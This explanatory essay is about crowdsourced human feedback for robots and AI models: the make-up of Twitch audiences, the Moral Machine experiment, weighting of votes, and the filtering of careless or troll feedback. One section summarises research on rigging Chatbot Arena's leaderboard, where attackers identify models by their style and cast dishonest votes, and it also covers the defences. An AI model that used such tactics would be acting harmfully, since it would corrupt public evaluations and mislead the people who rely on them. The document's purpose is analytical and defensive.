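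Suppose a researcher advertises a robot stream on a forum with 600 male and 400 female readers. If 10% of the men and 5% of the women stay long enough to vote, the stream has 60 male and 20 female voters. If the men cast 40 votes each and the women 20, men cast 2,400 of the 2,800 votes, or 86%, although they make up 60% of the forum's readers.

In 2015, Anetsberger and Bongard advertised their stream on several Reddit forums. These posts linked to a main post on r/artificial, a forum about artificial intelligence, which sent people to an agreement page and then to Twitch, so many participants had followed several links before they saw a robot. In 2019, Matthews and Bongard recruited through r/artificial again and through the Twitch Plays group, a collection of streams whose audiences play games together. Others probably found the public stream on their own.

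These channels cost nothing and reach people who might enjoy the project, but many people never see them. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 26% of US adults use Reddit. About four in ten college graduates use it, compared with 15% of people with a high school education or less. Men and adults under 30 are also more likely to use it. Men make up 67% of the Americans who regularly get news there, according to Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025). Readers of r/artificial in 2015 may have been an even narrower group, since they had sought out a forum on one technical subject.

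Nobody recorded how the people who stayed differed from those who left. Among those who stayed, the most active viewer of the last stream cast about as many votes as 100 average participants.

In 2019, the software also rejected any command containing a word outside word2vec's vocabulary. That vocabulary and the on-screen question were in English, so a viewer who proposed a command in Turkish would probably have received a message saying that the robots could not use it.

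### Diverse trainers whom nobody counted

The participants were anonymous, and none of the papers on the three streams reports their age, sex, education or country. Matthews and Bongard end their paper with the hope that robots may one day "resist bias by having been evolved by diverse human trainers", but they had no way of knowing whether their own trainers were diverse.

Even a diverse audience would not have been enough, because the software pooled everyone's votes. Under the 2017 scoring, a robot that satisfied 60 viewers and failed 40 had an obedience score of 20, the same as one that satisfied 20 viewers and failed nobody. If the 40 were mostly from one group, the score would not show it. Mahoor and colleagues raise a similar problem with an earlier method in which a robot learns one person's values. They say it is unclear how such a robot could serve a group whose members want different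 things. Adding up votes settles such disagreements in favour of the larger side.

Figures for Twitch as a whole give a rough idea of who might have been watching. Amazon Ads' *Curious about Twitch ads?*, a guide for advertisers from the site's owner, reports an average of 35 million users a day in 2022, nearly 70% of them aged 18 to 34. Amazon has a commercial reason to emphasise a young audience, but CivicScience's *Twitch’s Growing Footprint Among Americans Signals Its Potential Beyond Gaming* also suggests one. In its US poll, 30% of adults under 30 watch Twitch at least weekly, compared with 21% of those aged 30 to 44.

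The same poll found that 30% of men and 20% of women ever watch Twitch, which would make the US audience 60% male if the population had equal numbers of each. StreamScheme's *Twitch Statistics*, a guide for people who run channels, puts the worldwide figure at 72.9% in January 2026, but it relies on estimates of web traffic, which are less dependable than a survey. The gap could also be real if men watch more often than women, because the poll counts someone who watches once a year the same as someone who watches every day. By StreamScheme's figures, the US supplied about 23% of Twitch's traffic in December 2025, Russia 10% and Germany 9%.

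We can reasonably guess that most of the robots' trainers were young men, but the 827 voters were a tiny part of Twitch's audience and had chosen a channel very different from most others. Even an exact profile of Twitch's audience would not show who cast which vote.

### The Moral Machine

The largest game-like collection of judgements about how machines should behave has much better information about its participants. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should save when its brakes fail. For each dilemma, they click on whichever of two outcomes they think is better. In one example, a car that stays on course will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it.

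A session has 13 dilemmas. The software varies nine factors:

- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or old
- people crossing legally or jaywalking
- fit or less fit people
- people of higher or lower social status.

Some dilemmas also include criminals, doctors or pregnant women, mostly to keep the game from becoming repetitive. Awad and colleagues wanted a huge crowd because a dozen such preferences can combine into millions of scenes, far too many for an ordinary survey. The site was available in ten languages, and more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions, or about 17 each.

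To measure the importance of each factor, the researchers calculated a difference between two probabilities. For age, it is

effect = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old),

averaged over all the other features of the scenes. The result was 0.49. If one outcome always spares the young and the other the old, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. The preferences for saving humans over animals and for saving more lives were also among the strongest. Visitors had only a weak preference for saving women over men or pedestrians over passengers.

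The standard error of the age effect was 0.0008, so chance in the sampling could hardly have changed the estimate. But the standard error doesn't measure how representative the visitors were, and adding another ten million of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise.

### Who answered the dilemmas?

After a session, visitors could fill in a survey about themselves. About 493,000 did, roughly a fifth of the total. Most were men, had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. Awad and colleagues compared the US respondents with census data and reweighted their answers to match the population. They took the results as a sign that the data were reliable, but still warned policymakers not to treat the experiment as conclusive evidence of what society wants.

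Respondents' age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to their preferences. None of these characteristics changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1, and none reversed a preference. Men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, by 0.06, though both groups preferred to spare them. More religious respondents were more inclined to spare humans over animals.

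The surplus of young men is therefore less of a concern, since replacing some of them with older women who visited the site would not have changed the main results. But the results may still not represent people who would never visit. An elderly woman who enjoys an online game about driverless cars may have more in common with the young men on the site than with her neighbours. The survey could not test this, because everyone in it had chosen to play.

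Countries differed more clearly. For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the researchers calculated all nine effects and put them on a common scale. They then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each country on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. This produced three clusters:

- A Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
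- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- A Southern cluster contains Latin American countries and some places with French influence, including France itself.

The preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The clusters broadly match an existing map of the world's cultures, and random clicking would be unlikely to produce that match. However, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. The country with the most respondents supplied almost a fifth of all participants, so a worldwide average that counts every answer equally reflects its views much more than those of most other countries.

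### Turning the votes into a driving rule

The Moral Machine's researchers set out to study people, but several of them then helped to build a system that used the answers to make decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million voters. Their method has four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes.
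2. Software learns a model of each voter's preferences, with a weight for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims or their age.
3. It combines the individual models into one by averaging their weights.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, the software uses the combined model to predict how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner.

The model gives each outcome an average score and adds random variation for differences of opinion. The chance that a voter prefers outcome A to outcome B is

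P(A preferred to B) = Φ(score of A − score of B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the scores into a probability. For example, suppose every life saved is worth 0.5 and saving people who crossed legally adds 0.3. Saving three jaywalkers scores 1.5, and saving two law-abiding pedestrians scores 1.3. The gap of 0.2 gives a 58% chance that a voter prefers to save the jaywalkers.

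Voting rules can produce different winners when there are more than two options. An option that few people rank first may still win under a rule that also rewards second places. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their system avoids this problem because, in the combined model, the outcome with the highest average score is a winner under all the common voting rules. The car therefore only needs to calculate the scores and choose the outcome with the highest one.

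The proof is useful, but it applies to the combined model rather than to the public. The model treats all voters as variations on a single average voter. If real voters belong to two opposed camps, averaging hides the conflict before the voting rule is applied.

Each voter's model is also built from little data. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a few dozen comparisons per voter, but the Moral Machine's voters supplied an average of 14. Any one person's model could therefore be badly wrong, although errors may partly cancel out when the software averages more than a million models.

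### Should a car follow the vote?

One objection is that the data were not collected to automate decisions. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad had called the experiment's original purpose purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues openly say that their work began when they realised the answers could also be used for automation. Reusing data is common and not a fault in itself, but clicking through 13 cartoon accidents is different from deciding what cars should do. Visitors might have answered more carefully if they had known that a machine could one day follow their choices.

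A deeper objection is that a popular choice can still be wrong. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age, but the Moral Machine's visitors strongly preferred to save the young. Awad and colleagues argue that a government that rejects this preference should be ready to explain why, but they do not conclude that governments must follow it.

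Noothigattu and colleagues answer part of this objection by making the vote a last resort. The car uses it only after every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law does not settle the matter, so a legal ban on using age would take precedence over the vote. This makes the proposal safer but leaves the vote less to decide. If the German commission's rules were in force, two of the three strongest preferences would have no effect, because the rules already put humans before animals and forbid choosing by age.

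Supporters can also reply that somebody has to choose. Ethicists have disagreed about such cases for centuries, and Awad and colleagues argue that neither ethicists nor engineers should decide alone, since the public may refuse to use cars programmed with principles it rejects. Noothigattu and colleagues cite another argument, that pooling many people's moral views can cancel out individual mistakes. This works when people make different mistakes, but averaging preserves a prejudice that most of them share.

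Minorities have a particular reason to worry. Suppose 70% of voters care only about the number of lives saved, and 30% care only about protecting people who cross legally. If each group gives its own concern a weight of 1, the averaged model gives 0.7 points for each life saved and another 0.3 if that person was crossing legally. A car can either stay on course and kill a group of jaywalkers, or swerve and kill a smaller group of law-abiding pedestrians. The majority wants it to swerve, and the minority wants it to stay on course. The car stays on course only if

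0.3 × law-abiding pedestrians > 0.7 × extra lives lost by staying.

If both numbers can be anything from 1 to 5, the minority gets its way in 4 of the 25 cases, or 16%, although it makes up 30% of the voters. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) finds that, under this kind of averaging, a minority wins less than its proportional share of disputes even when everyone answers honestly. Averaging still serves the minority better than a separate majority vote on each dilemma, in which it would lose every dispute.

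Some uses of public judgements carry less risk. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a study in which 289 online workers compared types of kidney patient. The system first found the ways of matching donors that helped the most patients, and used the workers' preferences only to choose between them. An unrepresentative crowd could still influence who received a kidney, but it could not reduce the number of patients who got one. Noothigattu and colleagues object to how the study used its numbers. If 90% of people would treat a young patient before an old one, that percentage measures how many people agree and does not mean that the young patient's treatment is worth nine times as much.

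### Correcting an unbalanced crowd

When researchers know who their participants are, they can give more weight to the people who are underrepresented. The weight for each group is

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample.

Suppose 100 people watch a household robot and say whether they approve of how it behaves. Group A makes up 80% of this sample but 50% of the population, and everyone else is in group B.

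| | People in sample | Approve | Weight | Weighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 48 (60%) | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 30 |
| Group B | 20 | 6 (30%) | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | | 45 |

Reweighting lowers approval from 54% in the sample to 45% in the population, which turns a majority into a minority. An unbalanced crowd distorts the result only when the groups judge differently, so reweighting would have changed nothing if both groups had approved at the same rate.

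The correction has a cost. Each person in group B now counts four times as much as a person in group A, so a few unusual answers from B can move the total. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is

effective size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights.

The effective sample size is 100² / 156.25 = 64, so the 100 weighted answers are about as precise as 64 answers from a balanced sample. With so few people, the true approval rate could easily be on either side of 50%.

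Projects that collect votes must also decide whether to weight votes or people. If one viewer casts thousands of votes, a researcher can average that viewer's votes on each question and count the viewer once. Otherwise, the weights would correct the balance between groups but still let that viewer's votes dominate the result for their group.

### Why the Vermont votes cannot be corrected

Reweighting requires the researcher to know which group each answer came from, not just the make-up of the audience. Suppose the researcher in the example knows that the sample was 80% group A and that 54% approved, but not who approved. If nobody in group B approved, group A's approval rate was 67.5%, and approval in the population would be about 34%. If everyone in group B approved, group A's rate was 42.5%, and approval in the population would be about 71%. Any figure between 34% and 71% is also consistent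 with the votes.

The Vermont votes have this problem, and the make-up of the audience is also unknown. Better figures on Twitch's viewers would not solve it. A short optional survey like the Moral Machine's would have helped, although viewers who fill in surveys may differ from those who don't, and some might have left when asked personal questions.

A missing group is harder to deal with. If group B had not taken part, its weight would be 0.5 / 0, which is undefined. With 60% approval in group A, approval in the whole population could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, and someone would have to ask group B to find out. The same problem can be hidden inside a group that did take part. Giving ten female viewers of a robot stream extra weight makes them represent all women, including those who would never watch one.

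Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on language models' answers, also draws on a self-selected public. Its developers wrote in 2024 that they expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Such visitors may be good at spotting faulty code but may also forgive technical language that would confuse others. The choice of crowd had a measurable effect in Facebook's LIGHT game, where players' lines hardly helped the model predict lines written by paid workers.

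### When the audience matters

For some questions, it makes little difference who answers. Nearly anyone who can see the screen can judge whether a robot jumped, so a crowd of young men should do about as well as any other crowd. When two viewers disagree, one of them has probably missed the movement, misread the command or typed the wrong letter. More votes will usually reveal the right answer, and a ground-contact sensor can help to check it.

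Even a simple command can mean different things to different people. In 2017, two viewers watching the same robot differed on where walking ends and running begins. What counts as "dancing" might vary between cultures, and viewers have few shared standards for "being interesting" beyond their tastes. More votes from the same audience would then measure that audience's taste more precisely, which may not be what the researcher wanted.

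Household robots will raise both kinds of question. People can easily agree on whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf, but whether it should throw away an old newspaper, enter a bedroom without knocking or break down a door to fetch medicine depends on the people who live in the home. For such decisions, even a perfectly representative sample of the public could give the wrong answer for a particular household.

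Researchers can test whether judgements depend on people's backgrounds by showing the same clips to different groups and comparing their approval rates. If the rates match, researchers can use whichever crowd is easiest to recruit, but if they differ greatly, researchers have to decide whose judgement the robot should follow.

The audience can also affect what a robot is asked to do, before anyone judges it, because viewers of the Vermont streams chose the commands. Almost anyone could have fairly judged the jumps they asked for in 2015, but a different crowd might have asked for something else.

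## Wrong, careless and hostile feedback, and how it is filtered

An audience with the right mix of people can still give bad feedback. A viewer who votes that a robot failed to run may have meant to vote on a different robot, or may define running more strictly than most people. She may also have typed without looking, or be trying to spoil the experiment. These votes look the same in a database, but they cause different problems and need different fixes.

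| Fault | Example | Effect on the scores | Main cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the wrong behaviour | A late "no" counts against the next robot | Good and bad robots look more alike | A label that ties each vote to its robot |
| Honest disagreement | One viewer's running is another's walking | The score depends on who is watching | A clearer question, or separate scores for different people |
| Carelessness | A viewer types "y" every time | Depends on the viewer's habits | Test questions, and less weight for careless viewers |
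| Sabotage | A viewer backs the worse robot on purpose | The saboteur chooses who gains | Finding and excluding the accounts responsible |

### What each fault does to the scores

Votes on the wrong robot are the least harmful, provided they land at random. If a share m of all votes goes astray, a robot's expected score is

(1 − m) × the robot's own average + m × the average of all robots.

Suppose 20% of votes are credited to the wrong robot and the average robot scores −0.4. A robot that should score 0.5 then gets 0.32, and one that should score −0.9 gets −0.8. The better robot still scores higher, but the gap is a fifth smaller, and the researchers need roughly 50% more votes to detect it. The colour letters on the Vermont streams were a simple way to avoid most of this loss.

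Honest disagreement is harder to resolve because nobody has made a mistake. The two viewers who disagreed in 2017 about whether a robot was running began to argue only after both had voted. The one who had voted no conceded that the robot was getting "closer". A narrower command, such as "run with all your feet off the ground at once", might have settled the question.

Careful people also disagree about text. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, asked four computer science students to judge chatbots' answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for help. The researchers measured agreement with

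kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, and 0.2 if raters agree 60% of the time when chance alone would give 50%. Across four pairs of chatbots and five aspects of the writing, the students' kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. The study was small, but it suggests that a common filter, removing raters who disagree with the others, may remove thoughtful people with different standards.

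Careless people who answer at random do the same damage as stray votes. Zhao and colleagues tested how much random votes affect a ranking by substituting them for some of 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the site where visitors compare language models. With 10% random votes, two of the three models they followed moved five places. One of the two had dropped two places at 5% and then rose five at 10%. Random votes don't favour any model, so most of this movement was probably chance among models with similar scores and few votes. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the data. Nobody knows what share of real visitors vote at random.

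Careless habits can be worse than random answers. A viewer of the 2017 stream who always typed "y" would have helped whichever robots appeared while he was online. In 2019, each robot kept its own colour, so a viewer who always typed "r" would have repeatedly given the red robot wins.

A saboteur who always votes for the option they think is worse does twice as much harm as someone who votes at random, since half of the random votes are right by luck. In a comparison that 60% of honest viewers get right, replacing 10% of the voters with random ones lowers the share of correct votes to 59%, and replacing them with saboteurs lowers it to 58%. Neither change would matter much in a large crowd. Saboteurs become dangerous when they concentrate on a close contest or when there are few honest votes to outweigh theirs. Aleta and Moreno estimate that griefers made up between 1% and 7% of the most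 active Pokémon players at the ledge.

### When a majority can be trusted

The simplest protection against mistakes is to ask several people and go with the majority. Suppose each viewer is right 70% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, or about 78%.

If eleven viewers vote independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 92% of the time. The majority will be wrong just as often if each viewer has a 70% chance of misunderstanding an unusual command.

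Viewers' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If one of the three viewers copies another, those two always outvote the third, and the majority is right only 70% of the time, which is no better than asking one viewer. If ten viewers copy the first, the robot gets a unanimous score that looks very reliable but is still wrong 30% of the time.

The Vermont streams made it easy for viewers to copy each other's votes. In 2015 and 2017, the screen showed how many yes and no votes the current robot had received, and each vote was a public chat message that showed who had cast it. Mahoor and colleagues report that viewers corrected and sometimes copied each other, though they do not say how often. Hiding the tally until voting closed would have helped a little. Hiding the individual votes would have meant moving voting out of the chat, perhaps to a web page with buttons, and losing some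 of the chat's simplicity and company.

Mahoor and colleagues also tested their critics on shuffled votes, which helped check whether the crowd as a whole was voting at random. If it had been, the critics would have predicted the real votes no better than the shuffled ones. Most critics predicted the real votes better, so viewers were at least partly responding to what they saw. The test can't identify which viewers were careless.

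### Giving reliable people more weight

A majority vote counts everyone equally, which wastes information if some people are known to be more reliable. Suppose three viewers judge whether a robot jumped. One, who is right 90% of the time, says yes, and the other two, who are each right 60% of the time, say no. The result of the vote is no, even though the most reliable viewer said yes.

If the robot did jump, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it did not, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. When a jump and a failure are equally likely beforehand,

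P(jumped) = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8.

The weighted answer is therefore yes, with 80% confidence. The reliable viewer's vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, while each of the other votes multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. It would take six of the less reliable viewers to outvote the reliable one.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If robots obeyed about 28% of the time, in line with the share of yes votes in 2015, the starting odds would be 0.28 / 0.72, or about 0.39, and the same three answers would give a 61% chance of a jump instead of 80%.

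In practice, nobody tells the researcher how reliable each viewer is. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the raters' reliability and the correct answers together, without an answer key:

1. Take the majority answer on each item as a first guess.
2. Measure how often each rater agrees with these guesses.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, as in the example above.
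4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The full method gives each rater two error rates, one for items where the right answer is yes and one for items where it is no. This lets it detect a viewer who always types "y", whose error rate is zero on successes and 100% on failures. That viewer's "y" is equally likely whether the attempt succeeded or failed, so it leaves the odds of success unchanged.

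The method makes two assumptions that may not hold for a live audience. First, it assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If several viewers copy each other, their agreement makes them all look reliable, and the ratings of a viewer who disagrees count for less even when she is right. Second, it assumes that each item has a right answer. If viewers were judging "being interesting", the method would treat unusual taste as a high error rate and gradually stop counting the ratings of people who had it.

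### One vote per robot

These methods could hardly be used on the Vermont stream, because few runs received more than one vote. Anetsberger and Bongard report an average of about 1.18 votes in 2015 for each run that received any. After counting one vote for each of these runs, only 1,115 votes remain. At most 1,115 runs can therefore have had a second vote, so at least 83% of the verdicts came from a single vote. At most 557 runs could have been decided by a majority of three votes.

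It was no easier to tell which viewers were reliable. At most 2,230 votes were for runs that received more than one vote, or about five for each of the 424 participants. Researchers could only have compared these with the votes of other viewers, who could also be wrong. Even with the correct answers, five votes would be weak evidence, because a viewer who is right 60% of the time would get at least four of them right about a third of the time.

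The group could have collected ten votes on each of 750 runs, which would have allowed both majority voting and reliability weights but covered far fewer runs. Whether that would have been better depends on how the votes are used. A critic learns from many similar runs, so an occasional mistaken vote has little effect, but in the 2017 and 2019 versions a single mistaken vote could help to delete a robot.

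### Telling helpers from trolls

Another approach compares each person's answers with a model's predictions, so that every item doesn't need a second voter. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this at Meta AI for chatbots that learn from the public. They trained a program to tell offensive messages from safe ones when some of the people labelling them were trolls.

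The experiments used real messages and simulated trolls. In each one, the researchers divided 200 messages among users, about ten per user, and made half of the users trolls. An ordinary troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find bad labels, the software split the data into several parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared the model's predictions with the labels in the remaining part. It repeated this for every part.

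The software could then remove individual labels that disagreed with the model, or everything from a user who disagreed too often, or both. This table shows how often the final program was wrong, counting errors on safe and offensive messages equally. A "gaslight troll" submits only offensive messages, worded to be hard to recognise, and labels them all as safe.

| What the software removed | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with gaslight trolls |
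|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 12% | 28% |
| Everything from trolls, using the true answers | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two filters removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls. Removing users alone worked less well, partly because it also discarded the correct labels that ordinary trolls sometimes gave. When all the users were helpers, the combined filter raised the error from 4% to 5% because it discarded some good data.

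A softer version gives every label a score:

score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels.

Trust in a label is the probability the model assigns to that label. When the model is unsure, the user's record can decide whether the label is kept. Suppose two users each label a message as safe, the model gives each message a 70% chance of being safe, and α is 0.5, which weights the label's trust and the user's record equally. If the first user's other labels have an average trust of 0.9, that user's label scores 0.8. If the second user's other labels average 0.2, that user's label scores 0.45 and may fall below the threshold for keeping it.

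Against gaslight trolls, none of the filters improved on ordinary training, and most did much worse. Every subtle insult in the training data came from a troll and was labeled "safe", so the models had no correctly labeled examples to learn from and treated the wrong people as likely trolls.

Ju and colleagues also tried the softer method on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. It found troll-like messages better than a method that assessed each message separately. In this test, the software used an existing program trained on clean data, which avoids the gaslight problem. This suggests that a project should collect a small set of trusted judgements before it opens to the public. Paid workers considered 31% of a larger sample of BlenderBot messages to be poor, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. A public chatbot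 is thus likely to get a lot of bad input, but far less than it would if half its users were trolls.

The method could suit a robot stream, because viewers in 2015 cast an average of 18 votes each, more than the simulated users' ten labels. A critic could predict each vote, and the filter could flag viewers who disagreed with the predictions nearly every time. But the Vermont critics still made many errors, so the filter would make many too. It would also penalize a viewer who kept voting no because she thought that running requires every foot to leave the ground. The software would have a record of her disagreements with the critic's predictions but not of her reason for them.

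### Keeping the crowd away from the steering wheel

Researchers can use votes in ways that make mistakes do little harm, instead of finding the bad votes. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration). It uses people's answers to influence where the robot practises, but never to determine which movements are correct.

1. A person sees a goal and two situations the robot has been in, and clicks on the one that is closer to the goal.
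2. A neural network learns from these clicks to estimate the distance between any situation and the goal.
3. The robot picks a situation that seems close, returns to it and tries random movements from there.
4. The robot's policy learns from recordings of everything it has done. Software relabels each recording with the place where the robot actually ended up.

The fourth step protects the policy. If a robot tries to open a microwave and accidentally opens a cupboard, the recording is a failed attempt at the microwave but a good demonstration of how to open the cupboard, whatever anyone clicked. Hirose and colleagues relabelled driving data on a similar principle, keeping a player's choice of where to go while replacing the steering.

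In step 3, the chance of picking a situation is proportional to

exp(−α × estimated distance to the goal),

where α sets how much the robot trusts the estimates. Suppose there are two situations with estimated distances of 1 and 3. If α is 1, the robot picks the nearer one 88% of the time. If bad clicks have reversed the estimates, it still practises from the right place 12% of the time, so learning is slower but doesn't stop. A robot that used the crowd's estimates as its reward could instead learn to stay in the wrong place.

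Torne and colleagues tested the method with 109 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries, who gave 2,678 answers. A simulated robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in turn. The researchers suggested that each person give 30 answers, which took less than two minutes on average. The robot learned the task, and did better with the crowd's answers than with answers generated from a formula or with 1,670 answers from just four people. The researchers take the second result as a sign that a varied crowd does no harm, but the comparison was not fair because the crowd gave 60% more answers than the four people did.

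The volunteers were acquaintances of the team and had an "I don't know" button, so there was probably little sabotage or guessing. The evidence that HuGE can tolerate bad feedback comes mainly from separate tests, where the researchers added errors to computer-generated answers. The robot took longer but still succeeded. Random errors are easier to overcome than repeated errors from a group of people who keep sending the robot to the same dead end. Torne and colleagues argue that the policy would eventually learn the task even with wrong feedback or none, but this depends on the robot reaching the goal by chance, which could take impractically long on a difficult task.

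HuGE also suits an audience that comes and goes. The robot asked for 20 answers after every 50 attempts, and kept practising if nobody replied within 30 seconds. A physical robot learned to move objects from about 130 answers and to draw the letter U from 150, but it began with five demonstrations of each task, and one person gave all the answers.

The method needs a goal that a picture can show, such as an open microwave. Vermont viewers mostly asked for movements like walking, dancing and clapping, and no single picture shows whether a robot is doing these well. For these commands, a crowd's judgement would still have to act as the reward.

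### Vote-rigging at Chatbot Arena

Few people have anything to gain from making a simulated robot jump badly, but a high place on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard is valuable advertising for a language model. In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that a small number of dishonest votes could change the ranking. Both ran simulations on about 1.7 million past votes and did not manipulate the live leaderboard.

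Hiding the models' names is only a partial defence, because models have recognisable styles. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple programs that could tell with about 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a chosen model. Someone with such a program could vote for that model whenever it appeared.

The researchers write that fewer than 1,000 votes can move a model by one place. In their results for the top five models, six of the eight possible moves took fewer than 1,000 votes, but the full range was 163 to 3,125. Even 1,000 votes would be only about 0.06% of the total. But any one model rarely appears, so a cheat would have to go through many other comparisons to reach it. Counting those comparisons, moving a model by one place took between 10,000 and 196,000 visits to the voting page, which gives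 the site a much better chance of noticing.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that a cheat can also raise a model's rank by voting in matchups between other models, because the site calculates all the scores together. In their main simulation, 20,000 dishonest votes, or about 1.2% of the total, raised the target model by around ten places, compared with about four when the cheat voted only in matchups that included it. They report that a few hundred votes can be enough for a smaller improvement.

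The proposed defences mostly make cheating more expensive. Huang and colleagues calculate the cost as

accounts needed × cost per account + actions × cost per action + cost of the recognition program.

Without protection, an attacker needs only one account and actions are almost free, so the total cost is little more than the estimated $440 for the program. Requiring people to log in raises the cost per account. Limiting votes per account increases the number of accounts needed, and adding a puzzle that is hard for software raises the cost of each action.

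The site can also look for unusual voters. If the public prefers model A to model B 70% of the time, an ordinary voter would choose B in eight comparisons out of eight only 0.007% of the time (0.3⁸). Huang and colleagues' test flags anyone whose whole record would occur less than 1% of the time among ordinary users. It would also flag about one honest person in a hundred, and more if some groups have unusual tastes. A cheat who votes normally on most pairs can avoid being flagged. The researchers suggest publishing slightly altered scores to catch people who base their votes on the leaderboard, but this makes the leaderboard less accurate.

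Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against a strong favourite. In its strictest form, the filter removed every vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results. Their best cheating strategies still raised a model's ranking by at least six places. The filter would also distort results without any cheating, because the weaker model sometimes writes the better answer. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, removing B's wins makes it look as if A always wins.

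Both groups contacted the site's operators in 2024, before publishing, and the operators took the warnings seriously. In a note in Huang and colleagues' paper, the operators say they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. They already had voting limits, bot protection and a way to detect malicious users, and they were adding logins and another bot check. LMArena says in its leaderboard policy, updated in September 2025, that anyone can audit the ranking with its published code and the fraction of its data that it releases.

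The operators' note is only partly reassuring, because a careful cheat would look like an ordinary visitor. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated requests to the live site and were able to submit votes, choosing only ties to avoid affecting the results. The simulations show what would be possible with weak defences, but do not estimate how often anyone cheats.

Later work suggests that the problem remains. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested manipulation on Arena data and found that dishonest voting, choosing which models to enter and choosing which questions to ask could each change the ranking. The data set was smaller than the full leaderboard's, and the main results assume that cheaters can identify the models.

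Stronger checks may also change the audience. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently if they have to give up their anonymity. In an unpaid project, each extra step may also lead some honest visitors to leave.

### What rules and points can do

A game's rules can prevent some bad data. The ESP Game accepted a word only when two strangers agreed on it, and Project Kitchen's software could detect whether an ingredient was in the pan. Such rules work best for demonstrations, because a computer can often check the result of an action. Checking an opinion, such as whether a viewer really found a robot interesting, is much harder.

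Points can weaken these protections if they reward the wrong behavior. Mahoor and colleagues write that viewers of the 2017 Vermont stream earned a point for every vote or command. If so, a random vote earned as much as a careful one, and the quickest way onto the list of top scorers was to type as much as possible without watching the robots. Nobody has checked whether viewers did this. The temptation may have been small, because points that year earned viewers only a place on the list.

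If viewers had been scored on how often they agreed with each other, one who typed "n" every time would have earned a good score without looking at the screen, because most votes in 2015 were no.

Test questions would be a better basis for points. Ju and colleagues hid one conversation with a known answer in each paid worker's assignment and threw out all the work of anyone who got it wrong. A robot stream could do the same by occasionally showing a run that the researchers had already judged. Suppose 28% of these test runs are successes and each correct answer earns one point. A viewer who types "n" every time would average 0.72 points per test, while one who watches carefully and is right 80% of the time would average 0.80, so viewers would gain little by watching carefully.

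The researchers could fix this by paying more for the rarer answer:

points for a correct answer = 1 / share of test runs with that answer.

A correct yes is then worth about 3.6 points and a correct no about 1.4. Someone who always types the same letter earns an average of 1 point per test, whichever letter it is, while the careful viewer earns 1.6. If one run in 20 were a test, a viewer who watched continuously would see a test every ten minutes. Regular viewers would soon build up a record, but a visitor who stayed only a few minutes would probably leave before the first test.
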